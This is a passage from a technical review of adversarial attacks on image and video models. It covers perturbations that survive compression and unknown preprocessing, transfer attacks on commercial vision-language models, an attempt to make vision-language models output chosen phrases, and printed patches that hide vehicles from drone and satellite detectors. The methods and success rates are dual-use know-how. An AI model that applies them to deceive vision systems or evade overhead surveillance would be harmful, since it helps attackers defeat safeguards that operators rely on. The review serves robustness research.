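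Wang and colleagues suggest that models that did better under attack may have had adversarial training. Chance is a simpler explanation, since one percentage point is a single video. Wang and colleagues also don't say whether the models sampled the altered keyframes or whether the videos were recompressed after the attack. The benchmark limited every model to 64 frames per video, so a model that seems robust may have skipped some of the altered frames.

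The models in all three studies date from 2025 or earlier.

### Tests with real codecs

*Adversarial Deepfakes* (2020) aimed to keep altered videos effective after social networks compress them. Its method optimises perturbations over random image transformations with usable gradients, such as added noise, and the perturbations also withstood H.264 compression. *Protecting Your Video Content* (2025) reports that its perturbations survived conversion to another video format, but the conversion used FFV1, a lossless codec. Its "compression" test shrank the frames from 224 to 112 pixels a side, which tests resizing rather than lossy compression.

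Cakiroglu and colleagues tested H.264 more recently. They made small changes to AI-generated clips, with perturbation budgets of 1, 2 and 4, so that detectors would take them for real footage. They then compressed the successful clips again at the codec's default quality, as happens when someone uploads a video. Of the clips that had fooled STREAM, a published detector that reads the compressed video stream, 74% still did, compared with 84% for Tau-Anchor. Converting the clips to a height of 360 pixels, as some platforms do, undid more of the attacks. These percentages include any clips that compression alone would have caused the detector to miss.

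Such small perturbations probably survived for different reasons in the two cases. For STREAM, the median clip needed a budget of only 0.08 to escape detection. The smallest change a file can store is 1, so even the faintest attack pushed most clips far past the decision boundary. Tau-Anchor was much harder to fool, and the perturbations that succeeded may have been coarser, because its training had made it robust to fine ones.

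Cakiroglu and colleagues also tried the reverse attack, making real footage look AI-generated, and included the conversion to 360 pixels in the optimisation. Against Tau-Anchor, the attack caused no false alarms beyond those from the conversion alone. An attack optimised for the processing it will go through can therefore still fail when that processing is strong and the model is robust.

Their H.264 test is easier for the attacker than operational video would be. They altered every frame that the detectors read and compressed short clips made up of those frames, at roughly 8 frames a second, so the encoder never had a clean frame to copy from. Neighbouring frames also differ more at 8 frames a second than at 30, so the encoder has to store larger residuals, and more of a changing perturbation may survive. If an attacker altered only a few frames of an ordinary video, the codec would predict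 most of each altered frame from clean neighbours.

Few tests of faint perturbations seem to have used H.265. Results for H.264 may not carry over, because H.265 can use larger blocks and usually stores the same video with less data. Invisible watermarks also have to survive compression, but *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) notes that tests with real video codecs are uncommon in that field. It treats it as an open question whether a pattern that survives JPEG will survive a related codec.

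No one seems to have run the basic experiment on video-language models yet, which is to perturb a full-length video, compress it with H.264 or H.265 at several bit rates, and let the model sample frames at times the attacker can't predict. Drone footage would be especially useful to test because the whole picture moves and a limited radio link may force the encoder to discard more detail than it would for an ordinary upload.

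## Attackers who have the weights but not the processing chain

An attacker with a copy of a model's weights can compute exact gradients and test perturbations on their own computer as often as they like, but may still know little about what happens to an image before it reaches the model. When researchers have measured the effect, a single unknown processing step has often made an attack several times harder. Attackers can offset part of this difficulty by preparing for many possible steps at once.

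### What comes with the weights

The weights determine how a model turns pixels into an answer, but they don't include the camera's settings, the codec and its quality, the position of the tiles or the resizing code. These details matter because perturbations optimised for one camera mostly failed on another, and two programs can resize the same file very differently.

The final resizing step is the easiest for an attacker to learn. Sitawarin and colleagues note that most models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, come with their preprocessing settings. Those settings describe how to prepare an image file for the model, but not how an operator compressed a satellite scene or cut it into tiles beforehand. The operator may also have replaced the published resizing code with something faster.

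The operator may also have fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on their own imagery, so that the attacker's copy is only similar to the model in use. The linear model from earlier gives a rough estimate of how much this weakens the attack. Suppose all the weights are equal in magnitude and fine-tuning reverses the signs of 10% of them. Those 10% now work against the attack, so the shift in the score falls to 90% − 10% = 80% of what the attacker expected. The attack still succeeds if the expected shift was at least 25% larger than necessary. Real fine-tuning changes networks in less regular ways.

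### The cost of one unknown step

Sitawarin and colleagues measured how much knowing a processing step helps an attacker. Their attacker did not have the weights and could only send images to the complete system, including its processing, and receive a label for each. This kind of attack finds an image that the system misclassifies, then gradually moves it closer to the original while keeping the label wrong.

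An attacker who doesn't know about a processing step wastes much of this effort, because many trial changes never reach the model. The table adds other steps to the earlier resizing results for ResNet-18. It gives the average perturbation length, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The average was 3.6 without any processing.

| Processing step | Step unknown | Step known |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
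| Resizing from 1024 to 224 pixels | 16.5 to 25.5 | 3.7 to 6.0 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG at quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| A learned codec | 25.1 | 15.8 |
| A neural-network denoiser | 24.4 | 10.5 |

Attackers who knew about the JPEG step needed a smaller perturbation than with no processing, probably in part because JPEG's rounding can magnify a tiny change. Compression may also have moved some images closer to a wrong answer. Knowing about the learned codec removed less than half of the extra perturbation length that the codec had made necessary, and attackers still needed a perturbation more than four times as long as without processing.

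Sitawarin and colleagues conclude that getting the processing right matters more than using a stronger attack. Their resizing results support this, since the weakest of three attacks needed perturbations of length 5.8 to 9.1 when given the resizing method, while the strongest needed at least 16.5 without it. The conclusion doesn't hold for cropping, where the strongest attack did better without the information (4.2) than the weakest did with it (5.8). Extra queries didn't make up for missing information in the two cases they plotted. Progress levelled off after about 10,000 queries, and the uninformed attack never caught up.

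An attacker who can query the system can often identify a processing step before attacking. The attacker guesses a step, prepares different images that this step would make identical, and checks whether the system gives them the same label. Sitawarin and colleagues tried this on ten randomly chosen Hugging Face models for each kind of step. They needed about 49 queries on average to identify a resizing step from a list of common settings, 52 for a central crop of any size, and 70 for a JPEG quality between 50 and 100. When the target size for resizing could be anything from 200 to 800 pixels, the average rose to 632.

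### Several steps at once

Real processing chains combine steps, and Sitawarin and colleagues tested three combinations. In these tests the attacker wanted a particular wrong label, which is harder, so the average perturbation length without processing was 19.1 instead of 3.6.

| Chain | Chain unknown | Chain known |
|---|---|---|
| Resize from 1024 to 256, crop to 224, round to 8 bits | 122.4 | 97.9 |
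| Resize from 1024 to 256, crop to 224, JPEG at quality 60 | 283.1 | 153.7 |
| Resize from 512 to 224, round to 6 bits | 89.8 | 49.0 |

Part of the increase comes from the larger image, because the same change to every pixel has a greater total length when there are more pixels. For the chain with JPEG, the typical change per pixel value was about 41 steps on the 0 to 255 scale when the attacker didn't know the chain and 22 when they did, compared with 13 without processing. All three changes are large enough to be visible.

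The effects of unknown steps may multiply. Tested one at a time with the same attack, unmodelled resizing, cropping and JPEG increased the length by factors of about 4.7, 1.16 and 2.76, which multiply to about 15. The chain containing all three increased it by a factor of 14.8. The close match may be a coincidence, because this is a single chain and the separate resizing test used a slightly different target size.

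Knowing the chain helped much less than expected from the single-step results. The factors for known steps multiply to between 1.1 and 1.8, but the measured factor was 8, probably because of the search method. If the chain only crops and resizes, an attacker can work at the model's resolution and carry the result back exactly. Once the chain includes JPEG or rounding, the attacker has to search the full-size image, which has over three million values, and estimate the right direction from labels alone.

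### Working without queries

These figures don't translate directly into success rates for an attacker who has the weights but can't query the system. Such an attacker doesn't have to estimate gradients from labels. If they guess the processing chain correctly, they can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to compute usable gradients through all of it, and would probably need a much smaller change than 153.7.

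If attackers without query access guess the processing chain wrongly, they may do worse than the uninformed attackers in these tests. Those attackers sent every trial image through the real chain, so they could keep trying until one worked, and not knowing the chain only made their perturbations larger. Without queries, attackers get no feedback when a perturbation fails and can't probe the system to identify its processing steps.

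Sitawarin and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that processing was largely ineffective as a defence against attackers with the weights, whereas adding a little random noise to each input hindered all the attacks of the time that relied only on the model's output labels.

Some of the experiments described earlier come closer to the case of an attacker who has the weights but guesses the processing wrong. Dziedzic and Krishnan's perturbations for frequency-based compression mostly failed under other kinds of processing, and Shin and Song's perturbations for JPEG at quality 75 mostly failed at quality 50. Shin and Song largely solved this problem by preparing for several conditions at once, so an attacker who can list the plausible settings doesn't need to know which one the operator uses. However, both experiments varied only one processing step. An attacker facing five steps, each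 with four plausible settings, would have to prepare for 1,024 chains.

### Transfer between models

If the operator has fine-tuned the model or uses a different one, the attack also depends on transfer, the tendency of a perturbation made for one model to fool another. The linear model shows why transfer can work even when the two models have little in common. Suppose both models have weights that are all the same magnitude, and 55% of them match in sign. A perturbation made for the first model then has 55% − 45% = 10% as much effect on the second. For an image with 150,528 values, that is still about 39 times the typical effect of random noise of the same size.

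An attack is much less reliable on models other than the one it was computed for. *A Two-Stage Globally-Diverse Adversarial Attack for Vision-Language Pre-Training Models* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2026) attacked four models that match pictures with captions, using a perturbation budget of 8. The attack succeeded almost 100% of the time on the model it was computed for and between 29% and 98% on the others. It transferred best between two models with similar designs. The attack also changed one word in each caption, so altering the pictures alone would probably have succeeded less often.

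A common way to improve transfer is input diversity, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2019. At each step of the optimisation, the attacker shrinks the image by a random amount and pads it back to its original size before computing the gradient. This resembles expectation over transformation (EOT), but it is meant to stop the perturbation from relying on peculiarities of one model. Xie and colleagues found that success on the original model fell as success on other models rose.

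Random resizing can also make transfer worse. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, computed perturbations with a budget of 16 on two versions of ResNet-50, one ordinary and one trained on attacked images (adversarial training), and tested the perturbations on four other ImageNet classifiers. Random resizing raised the average success rate from 44.0% to 58.6% for perturbations computed on the ordinary version, but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% for those computed on the adversarially trained version.

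They then varied the strength of the adversarial training. The table shows how often the perturbations fooled one of the other classifiers, Swin-B, on 500 images.

| Budget used in adversarial training | Success without random resizing | Success with random resizing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 54.2% |
| 0.5 | 88.4% | 82.9% |
| 2 | 78.4% | 65.9% |
| 8 | 44.4% | 37.8% |

The choice of stand-in mattered more than the resizing. A small amount of adversarial training more than doubled the success rate, while random resizing changed it by at most 13 percentage points. On a second classifier, resizing made almost no difference at the lowest training budgets and was clearly harmful only at budgets of 2 or more.

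Jiang and Chen offer a tentative explanation. An ordinary model's gradient changes direction a lot when the image changes slightly, and averaging over resized copies cancels some of this noise. Adversarial training makes the gradient much steadier, so resizing has little noise to remove but still pushes the gradient away from its best direction. The effect was smaller on CIFAR-10 and close to zero on CIFAR-100, so it may depend on image size or on the models attacked.

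These results concern transfer to a different model, not survival through a resizing step. An attacker who expects the operator to shrink images still has reason to include resizing when computing the perturbation, even if it reduces transfer from their stand-in model. Someone testing a system's defences who leaves random resizing on by default risks making the system look more robust than it is.

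### Commercial vision-language models

People attacking commercial models have neither the weights nor full knowledge of how the company prepares images. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, made commercial models describe a different picture from the one they received. At each step, they cropped a random part of the image, covering at least half of it, and enlarged it to full size. They then adjusted the pixels so that three open image encoders represented the crop more like the target picture.

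With a budget of 16, the attack succeeded on 95% of 100 images with GPT-4o, 78% with Gemini 2.0 and 29% with Claude 3.5. Most attacks failed when the altered image was not cropped, although the uncropped version came closest to the target in the open encoders' representations. A near-perfect result on the attacker's own models therefore predicted success on other models poorly.

A follow-up by the same group tested models from 2026. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found that two crops sharing most of their pixels gave almost unrelated gradients, because a small shift changes the contents of every token block. Their solution was to average the gradients of $K$ crops at each step, which limits the variance to

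$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance for one crop and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between the crops' deviations from the mean gradient. With 10 crops and a correlation of 0.1, the variance falls to at most 19% of its original value.

The table gives success rates on 100 pairs of images. An attack counts as a success if an automated judge finds the model's description of the attacked image similar enough to its description of the target picture. The fourth column uses a stricter test, which requires the description to match every keyword that people assigned to the target.

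| Model | 2025 attack, budget 16 | 2026 attack, budget 16 | 2026 attack, budget 16, all keywords | 2026 attack, budget 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 20% | 13% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 16% | 20% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 18% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | 48% | not reported |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 47% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 35% | 20% |

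Current models are thus still vulnerable at a budget of 16, where people told to look for perturbations noticed them in 42% of the altered images. The exact rates are uncertain because a separate comparison in the same paper gave 58% rather than 76% for GPT-6 Luna at that budget, and a test on 1,000 pairs gave between 52% and 61% for the three GPT-6 models.

The perturbations also survived some compression that Zhao and colleagues had not optimised for. After JPEG compression at quality 75, the 2026 attack succeeded 97% of the time on GPT-4o (99% without compression), 68% on Claude 3.7 (67% without) and 82% on Gemini 2.5 (97% without). They did not repeat this test on the newer models. The 2025 experiments used images of only 224 by 224 pixels, so their success is weak evidence about perturbations in large scenes that an operator shrinks heavily.

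### A changed answer or a chosen one

An attacker who wants a vehicle to go unreported may accept any wrong answer, but one who wants the model to report a particular false object needs much more control. In the label-only tests by Sitawarin and colleagues, with no processing applied, the same attack needed a perturbation about nine times as large to force a chosen label as to cause any error (32.2 compared with 3.6). Processing can also cause the model to give a wrong label other than the one the attacker chose, as in many of the photographs that Athalye and colleagues took of their printed baseball.

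Liu and Lao (2026) measured the two outcomes separately in *VisInject*. They tried to make four small open vision-language models include one of seven phrases in their answers, such as an advertisement or a false claim about an election. They used a perturbation budget of 16 and compared 6,615 pairs of answers to clean and altered images.

| Outcome | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Wording of the answer changed noticeably | 66.4% |
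| Answer changed substantially, according to an AI judge | 46.6% |
| Answer contained anything related to the target phrase | 0.756% |
| Answer contained the phrase word for word, or nearly | 0.030% |

The last row represents two answers, both about a screenshot of computer code. In each, the model reported a web address that wasn't in the screenshot. Near misses were more common. For example, when the target phrase was a request for a card number, a model described a shipping bill as a payment receipt with an account number.

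An attacker with the weights could exceed these rates. Liu and Lao optimised an image for the phrase using the models' weights, then passed it through a separate network that converted it into a faint perturbation for ordinary pictures. That network partly erased the phrase. They cite earlier work in which attackers optimised the image directly and controlled the output of LLaVA, an open model, at least 80% of the time. Liu and Lao's experiment still shows that a high rate of changed answers is poor evidence that an attacker can choose the answer.

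The average of 66.4% also masks a large difference between models. Three of them changed their wording in at least 98.6% of pairs, while the fourth, BLIP-2, never did, even though the attack had used its weights. BLIP-2 was the only model whose software shrank the altered image, from 448 to 224 pixels a side, which may have averaged away the fine pattern. Liu and Lao think it more likely that the conversion network had already removed whatever would have affected BLIP-2. They also suggest that compressing each image into 32 tokens may have protected the model, but they tested none of these explanations.

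## Trials on aerial and satellite imagery

Most experiments that tested a perturbation through the whole overhead imaging process used printed adversarial patches. These patches are visible and have to be photographed, so the trials give only indirect evidence about faint changes to an image file. A patch may fail because of the air or the lens, which don't affect a digital perturbation, or succeed because of strong contrasts that a faint perturbation lacks.

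Two teams have filmed full-size patches on real cars from above. Hartnett and colleagues at RAND found that their patches failed completely in a desert, while a team in Australia reported success in a street and a car park.

### Ground sample distance and patch size

A patch $L$ metres wide covers

$$N = \frac{L}{g}$$

pixels from side to side, where $g$ is the ground sample distance. The finest stripes that the image can reproduce repeat every two pixels, or every $2g$ metres on the ground. The table applies this to a print 1.2 metres wide, about the most that fits on a car roof.

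| Ground sample distance | Pixels across the patch | Finest repeating pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 60 | 4 cm |
| 10 cm | 12 | 20 cm |
| 15 cm | 8 | 30 cm |
| 30 cm | 4 | 60 cm |

In a satellite image at 30 centimetres per pixel, the whole patch is a square of about 16 pixels. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), a study of printed decals seen from almost directly overhead, builds this sampling limit into the decal's design. Only structure coarser than the limit reaches the model, however the attacker rescales the pattern. An attacker who edits the image file avoids this limit. The study relies mainly on simulation and uses its physical test as a bound rather than a competing measurement.

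### The desert trial

Hartnett and colleagues hired a drone photographer to film a Jeep driving around a property in California's Mojave Desert. They collected 22 video sequences, mostly from 400 feet (122 metres), with some climbs, descents and swoops towards the vehicle. All but one had a resolution of 1920 by 1080 pixels. Sun glare, dust clouds and trees that partly hid the Jeep made conditions hard for both the detector and the attacker.

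The team attacked four versions of Faster R-CNN. One was trained only on everyday photographs, and the other three had extra training on images from satellites, aircraft or a low-flying drone. For each version, they computed one patch of 160 by 160 pixels and another of 320 by 320. They optimised each patch to maximise the detector's total error, which tends to create false detections inside the patch and can also suppress detections of real objects nearby.

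The team used expectation over transformation (EOT) for only one of the eight patches, the small one for the satellite-trained detector, and varied only its scale, from half to double.

The table gives average precision on digital test images. It omits the detector without extra training, which scored zero even on clean images. The random patches show how much of the drop in precision came from covering part of the picture.

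| Extra training | No patch | Small, random | Small, optimised | Large, random | Large, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Aircraft images | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Drone images | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.02 |

The patches clearly worked on the last two detectors, but sometimes by causing false detections rather than hiding objects. On the drone images, the detector still found the vehicle but also reported false ones. Its average recall, which measures how many of the real objects a detector finds, fell only from 0.77 to 0.74 with the small patch and 0.73 with the large one. The satellite-trained detector was poor to begin with. The winner of the contest for which its dataset was created scored 0.28.

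For the physical test, the team fixed prints 4 feet (1.22 metres) square to the Jeep's roof and laid patches on the ground along its route. They also tried smaller prints and several kinds of paper. They could not find any frame where a patch worked as intended. In their examples, the satellite-trained detector generally still reported the Jeep as a truck, and it detected no false objects on the patch.

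They checked several ways for a simple mistake. Close-up phone pictures of the prints produced many false detections, while a picture of a white wall produced none, so printing had not destroyed the pattern. A patch pasted digitally into a desert image also worked, so the unfamiliar background did not explain the failure. But when they photographed the Jeep with several prints attached, no false detections appeared on the prints.

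Hartnett and colleagues think scale was the main problem. The satellite images have a ground sample distance of 0.3 metres, so a patch 160 pixels wide corresponds to

$$160 \times 0.3 = 48 \text{ metres}$$

on the ground, with an area of 2,304 square metres. The print was about 40 times narrower. The camera then changed the scale again. The paper does not give the camera's field of view, but if it was 70 degrees and the drone looked straight down from 122 metres, each pixel covered about 9 centimetres. The patch would have been about 14 pixels wide in the frame, not the 160 for which the team had optimised it.

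In a purely digital example, shrinking either the patch or the picture to 89.5% of its size eliminated the effect. The patch optimised for scales from half to double did no better in the desert, but that range is far too narrow for a mismatch this large.

The team list many limitations of their work. They trained each detector for only one to eight hours, tested a single attack method and tried few printing options. Some of their evaluation was qualitative, and they made almost no use of EOT, which could have helped. They also did not compare the patches with ordinary camouflage or decoys, which an attacker might find easier to use.

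The team suspects that even with vastly greater resources it would be very hard to make patches that work in a wide range of conditions, but calls this conjecture. It concludes that such attacks pose no serious threat to current overhead detectors. The trial does not support a conclusion this strong, because the printed patches were much smaller than the ones the team had optimised.

### Cars in a street and a car park

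Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, optimised their patches on images of the two places where they later filmed the printed patches. They collected 780 images of a street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and 500 images of a car park from a drone at 60 metres.

Their target was YOLOv3, a detector that gives each candidate box an objectness score, its confidence that the box contains an object. They had trained it further on the same collection of aircraft images that Hartnett and colleagues used for one of their detectors. For a patch $P$ in training image $i$, they minimised

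$$L_i(P) = \max(S_i) + \delta\,\mathrm{NPS}(P) + \gamma\,\mathrm{TV}(P)$$

where $S_i$ is the set of objectness scores in the image. The non-printability score, NPS, penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. Total variation, TV, penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and so favours smooth patterns. The numbers $\delta$ and $\gamma$ set the weight of each penalty.

One design was an A0 sheet (1.189 by 0.841 metres) for the car's roof. The other was three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, placed around the car so that nobody had to touch it. During optimisation, the software drew each patch at roughly its real size relative to the scene, then randomly varied its size, rotation, brightness, contrast and noise, a form of EOT.

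The team filmed three cars and divided each car's average objectness score with a patch by its average score without one. A lower ratio means a stronger attack. In the first four columns, the cars were parked in the sun or shade, except in the "moving" column.

| Place and car | Roof, sun | Roof, shade | Roof, moving | Strips, sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street, grey | 0.251 | 0.255 | 0.343 | 0.429 |
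| Street, white | 0.285 | 0.197 | 0.286 | 0.748 |
| Car park, grey | 0.509 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Car park, white | 0.746 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Car park, blue | not tested | 0.208 | not tested | not tested |

If a car's score was 0.9 without a patch, a ratio of 0.25 would lower it to about 0.23, well below the 0.5 threshold the team used to collect detections. A ratio of 0.746 would lower it only to 0.67, so the detector would still report the car. The roof patches therefore worked well in the street, but their effect in the car park varied from car to car.

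The patch on the grey car in the street worked about as well in sun as in shade, while the patch on the white car worked better in shade. The blue car's results don't show whether lighting mattered, because the team filmed it only in shade and its score was already lower than the others' without a patch.

The physical test had no printed random pattern for comparison. In the digital tests, random patterns on roofs lowered scores by 29% in the street and 51% in the car park. The filmed patches in the sunny car park lowered scores by 49% and 25%, no more than a random pattern might have done. In the street, filmed roof patches lowered scores by 66% to 80%, far more than the 29% from random patterns, so the optimised pattern probably caused most of the drop. The thousands of video frames show only three cars, so they are far from independent measurements.

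Du and colleagues tested weather and season only in simulation, by adding rain, snow, fog, autumn leaves or changes in sunlight to images. The next table gives the average reduction in objectness score for roof patches.

| Patch | Street, ordinary images | Street, simulated weather | Car park, ordinary images | Car park, simulated weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised without weather | 71.2% | 61.5% | 87.8% | 76.8% |
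| Optimised with weather | 60.2% | 55.8% | 85.6% | 69.3% |
| Random pattern | 29.0% | 30.3% | 51.3% | 29.4% |

Simulated weather weakened the patches by about 10 percentage points. Designing the patches to withstand weather made them less effective, even when the test images contained the same kinds of weather. The team call this result curious and do not explain it. In digital tests of the street, the strips around the car achieved a reduction of 81.4% and did better than the roof patch, but they did worse than it when filmed.

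Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, also report that strips work best digitally, roof patches work best physically, and preparing for weather does not help. This is not independent confirmation, since their patch sizes match those of Du and colleagues, and their physical ratios for roof patches run from 0.197 to 0.343, exactly the range in the 2021 street tests.

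### Why the two trials disagree

**Altitude and patch size.** The desert print covered 1.49 square metres and the A0 sheet covered 1. But with the same camera, the A0 sheet seen from 60 metres would cover about 2.8 times as many pixels as the desert print seen from 122 metres. The higher pixel count probably helped Du and colleagues, but it can't fully explain the difference in results, because the desert patches also failed when the drone filmed from closer.

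**Viewing angle.** The desert drone followed a moving vehicle, so the angle changed constantly. Du and colleagues tested only from a balcony and from a drone at fixed height, and had optimised their patches on images from those positions. Their patches did better from the balcony, which probably had the more slanted view, than from the drone, but the distance, the camera and the patch also differed. Neither team varied the angle while keeping other conditions the same.

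The evidence is strongest for **match to the training data** as the explanation. Du and colleagues optimised each patch at its real size, in the place where they would film it. Hartnett and colleagues optimised theirs on other people's images, at sizes that would have covered tens of metres of ground. Hartnett and colleagues' digital patch worked in a desert image, which suggests that the size mattered more than the unfamiliar scenery.

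The choice of detector probably does not explain the failure in the desert trial, which used Faster R-CNN, while the Australian trial used YOLOv3. Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, attacked both detectors in digital tests with patches on aircraft and found Faster R-CNN the easier target. Taking average precision on clean images as 100%, their patches lowered YOLOv3 to 59.2% and Faster R-CNN to 32.9%. Random patches of the same size lowered them to 95.1% and 81.4%. For their physical tests, Lian and colleagues pasted photographs of printed patches into existing aerial images and photographed model aircraft, but they did not fly a camera over real ones.

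The desert team looked for false objects on the patch and for missed detections, while Du and colleagues, working in Australia, measured any fall in the objectness score. If a patch had lowered the Jeep's score from 0.9 to 0.7, the desert team would have counted it as a failure, but Du and colleagues would have counted it as a modest success.

Together, the trials suggest that a patch can survive the camera at 40 to 60 metres if the attacker knows the scene and prepares the patch at its real size. Neither trial tested a patch prepared this way at 122 metres. Separating the remaining explanations would require filming the same prints at several heights, alongside random patterns of the same size.

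### Early tests on satellite images

A satellite passes over the same place repeatedly, so a patch on the ground has to work despite changes in weather, vegetation and the position of the sun. In *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, Czaja, Fendley and colleagues (2018) studied this problem entirely in simulation. They believed theirs was the first study of adversarial examples in visible-light satellite imagery.

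They attacked a classifier that sorts satellite images into 63 kinds of place, such as "stadium" or "crop field". They chose 66 places with at least eight suitable images each, taken at different times, and kept only images that the classifier labelled correctly. They also excluded heavy cloud, a low sun and strongly slanted views, so these were favourable conditions. For each place, they looked for one patch $r$ that would produce the target label $\ell$ in several images, by minimising

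$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} J\big(t_i(x_i) \oplus t_i(r),\, \ell\big)$$

plus a penalty that encouraged the patch to blend into the scene. Here $t_i(x_i)$ is the $i$-th image of the place, $t_i(r)$ is the patch scaled to that image's ground sample distance, $\oplus$ means pasting the patch over the image, and $J$ is the loss. In place of EOT's random transformations, this method uses real images of the place taken on different dates.

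| Width of patch | Target label, patch designed on 1 image | Target label, patch designed on 4 images | Any wrong label, 1 image | Any wrong label, 4 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 11.9% | 31.3% | 38.1% | 51.7% |
| 40 m | 15.5% | 44.5% | 43.2% | 61.5% |
| 50 m | 19.2% | 53.1% | 50.8% | 67.3% |

Using more images helped more than enlarging the patch. The rates for target labels may still overstate the attack's success, because the team measured it over the whole sequence, apparently including the images used to design the patch. Those images made up as much as one eighth of a sequence in the first case and half in the second. The rates for any wrong label include errors caused simply by the patch covering the middle of the scene, and the experiment had no random patch to separate these from errors caused by the patch's pattern.

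Patches that covered more pixels succeeded more often. Larger places were harder to attack because the software shrank every image to the same size, so a patch of fixed width covered fewer pixels. Small changes between visits also affected the results. One patch on a helipad caused the classifier to label the first image "office building", but the classifier labelled a very similar second image correctly.

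The patches were 30 to 50 metres wide, similar in size to the 48-metre patch in the RAND calculation. A sheet that fits on a car roof is far smaller, so the study provides little evidence about hiding a single vehicle from a satellite.

### Patches that are easier to find than vehicles

A patch that hides a vehicle from one detector can reveal its position to another. In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) pasted ten existing patches onto satellite tiles and trained a detector to find the patches. The detector's F1 score, which accounts for both missed objects and false alarms, was 0.999 out of 1.

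He then made 24 new patches for drone images of buses, cars, trucks and vans. Many of the patches were partly transparent, which he hoped would make them harder to notice. He trained a patch detector on ten of them and tested it on all 24. The work was entirely digital, with no printed patches or new photographs.

| Patch | F1 for vehicles | F1 for patches |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.55 | not applicable |
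| Average of all 24 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| First black-and-white patch | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Second black-and-white patch | 0.38 | 0.12 |

On average, the patches were 24% easier to detect than the uncovered vehicles (0.68 versus 0.55). Larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better but were also easier to find, which is a drawback for an attacker who enlarges a patch so that more of it survives at a coarse ground sample distance.

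The two black-and-white patches hid vehicles and mostly escaped the patch detector. Van Etten thinks they escaped because they looked so different from the ten training patches. If so, a detector trained on similar patterns might catch them. Two other patches were also harder to find than an uncovered vehicle, but they lowered the vehicle score only from 0.55 to 0.49. The patch detector was not tested against haze, lens blur or printed colours, so it could be less accurate on real footage.

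### Coarser patterns

From a distance, a camera blends neighbouring colours in a patch, so an attacker may do better with larger areas of a single colour. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that builds such areas during optimisation. At each step, it groups pixels that are close together and similar in colour, then gives each group its average colour. During the backward pass, each pixel receives the average gradient of its group. The attack can therefore change the groups' colours and boundaries but can't rely on detail inside them.

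The team tested these patches on people seen from ground level, not on aerial images. In digital tests against YOLOv2, the best clustered patch lowered average precision from 100% to 16.3%, compared with 25.0% for an established patch and 92.2% for a random one. Clustering the pixels after optimisation, rather than during it, was less effective, lowering average precision to 30.6%.

For the physical test, the team showed the patches on a screen in front of life-size cardboard figures and filmed them from 2 to 9 metres. The clustered patches usually did better than the established one, but the results were erratic, and all the optimised patches tended to weaken with distance. The team did not report physical results for detectors other than the one they had optimised against, because the attack transferred too poorly.

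Even coarse patterns need a fair number of pixels. Patches with fewer than about 1,000 groups worked poorly in the digital tests. A square grid of 1,000 groups has about 32 on each side. At 30 centimetres per pixel, with one pixel per group, the patch would have to be about 9.5 metres wide. A patch 1.2 metres wide would need a ground sample distance below 4 centimetres. These figures are rough, since aerial detectors may need more or fewer groups than a person detector.

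Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, covered the whole image with simulated fog instead of using a patch. They generated smooth, cloud-like noise, blended it into images from two collections of aerial and satellite scenes, and adjusted it using the classifier's gradients. On the smaller collection, the attack made the classifiers mislabel 96.8% of the images they had originally labelled correctly. The team did not photograph or produce real fog.

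The fog survived compression only slightly better than the perturbations from two standard attacks. After JPEG compression at quality 50, its success rate against ResNet-50 fell from 96.6% to 30.1%, compared with 28.1% and 21.6% for the standard attacks. The gap was much larger when a strong smoothing filter was applied and the target was another classifier, DenseNet-121. There the fog succeeded 68.3% of the time, and the standard attacks 22.8% and 23.8%. Some of that difference may come from the fog itself, which removed 60% of the original picture's contrast. The comparison did not include unoptimised fog put through the same filter.

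The small size of the optimised perturbation helps explain the fog attack's weak result under JPEG. The attack adjusted the fog in 20 steps of one brightness level each, and blending reduced the effect of each step to 0.48 levels. Apart from some light smoothing, optimisation could therefore change a pixel by at most about 10 levels out of 255. The visible fog was mostly a fixed starting pattern, and a faint perturbation within it fooled the classifier. Nobody can shape real fog this precisely, so in practice this is an attack on the image file. Its losses under JPEG are more relevant to such attacks than the failure of printed patches in the desert.

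## Adding processing steps as a defence

Most of the steps described so far serve other purposes, such as saving space or fitting the image to the model, and any perturbation they remove is a by-product. An operator can also add a step purely to remove perturbations. This takes extra computation and usually makes the model slightly worse on clean images, but the operator can choose the step freely, vary it at random and retrain the model to cope with it. The step has to come after the last point where an attacker can alter the file.

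Many such defences worked against existing attacks but failed once attackers included the new step in their calculations.

### Five transformations

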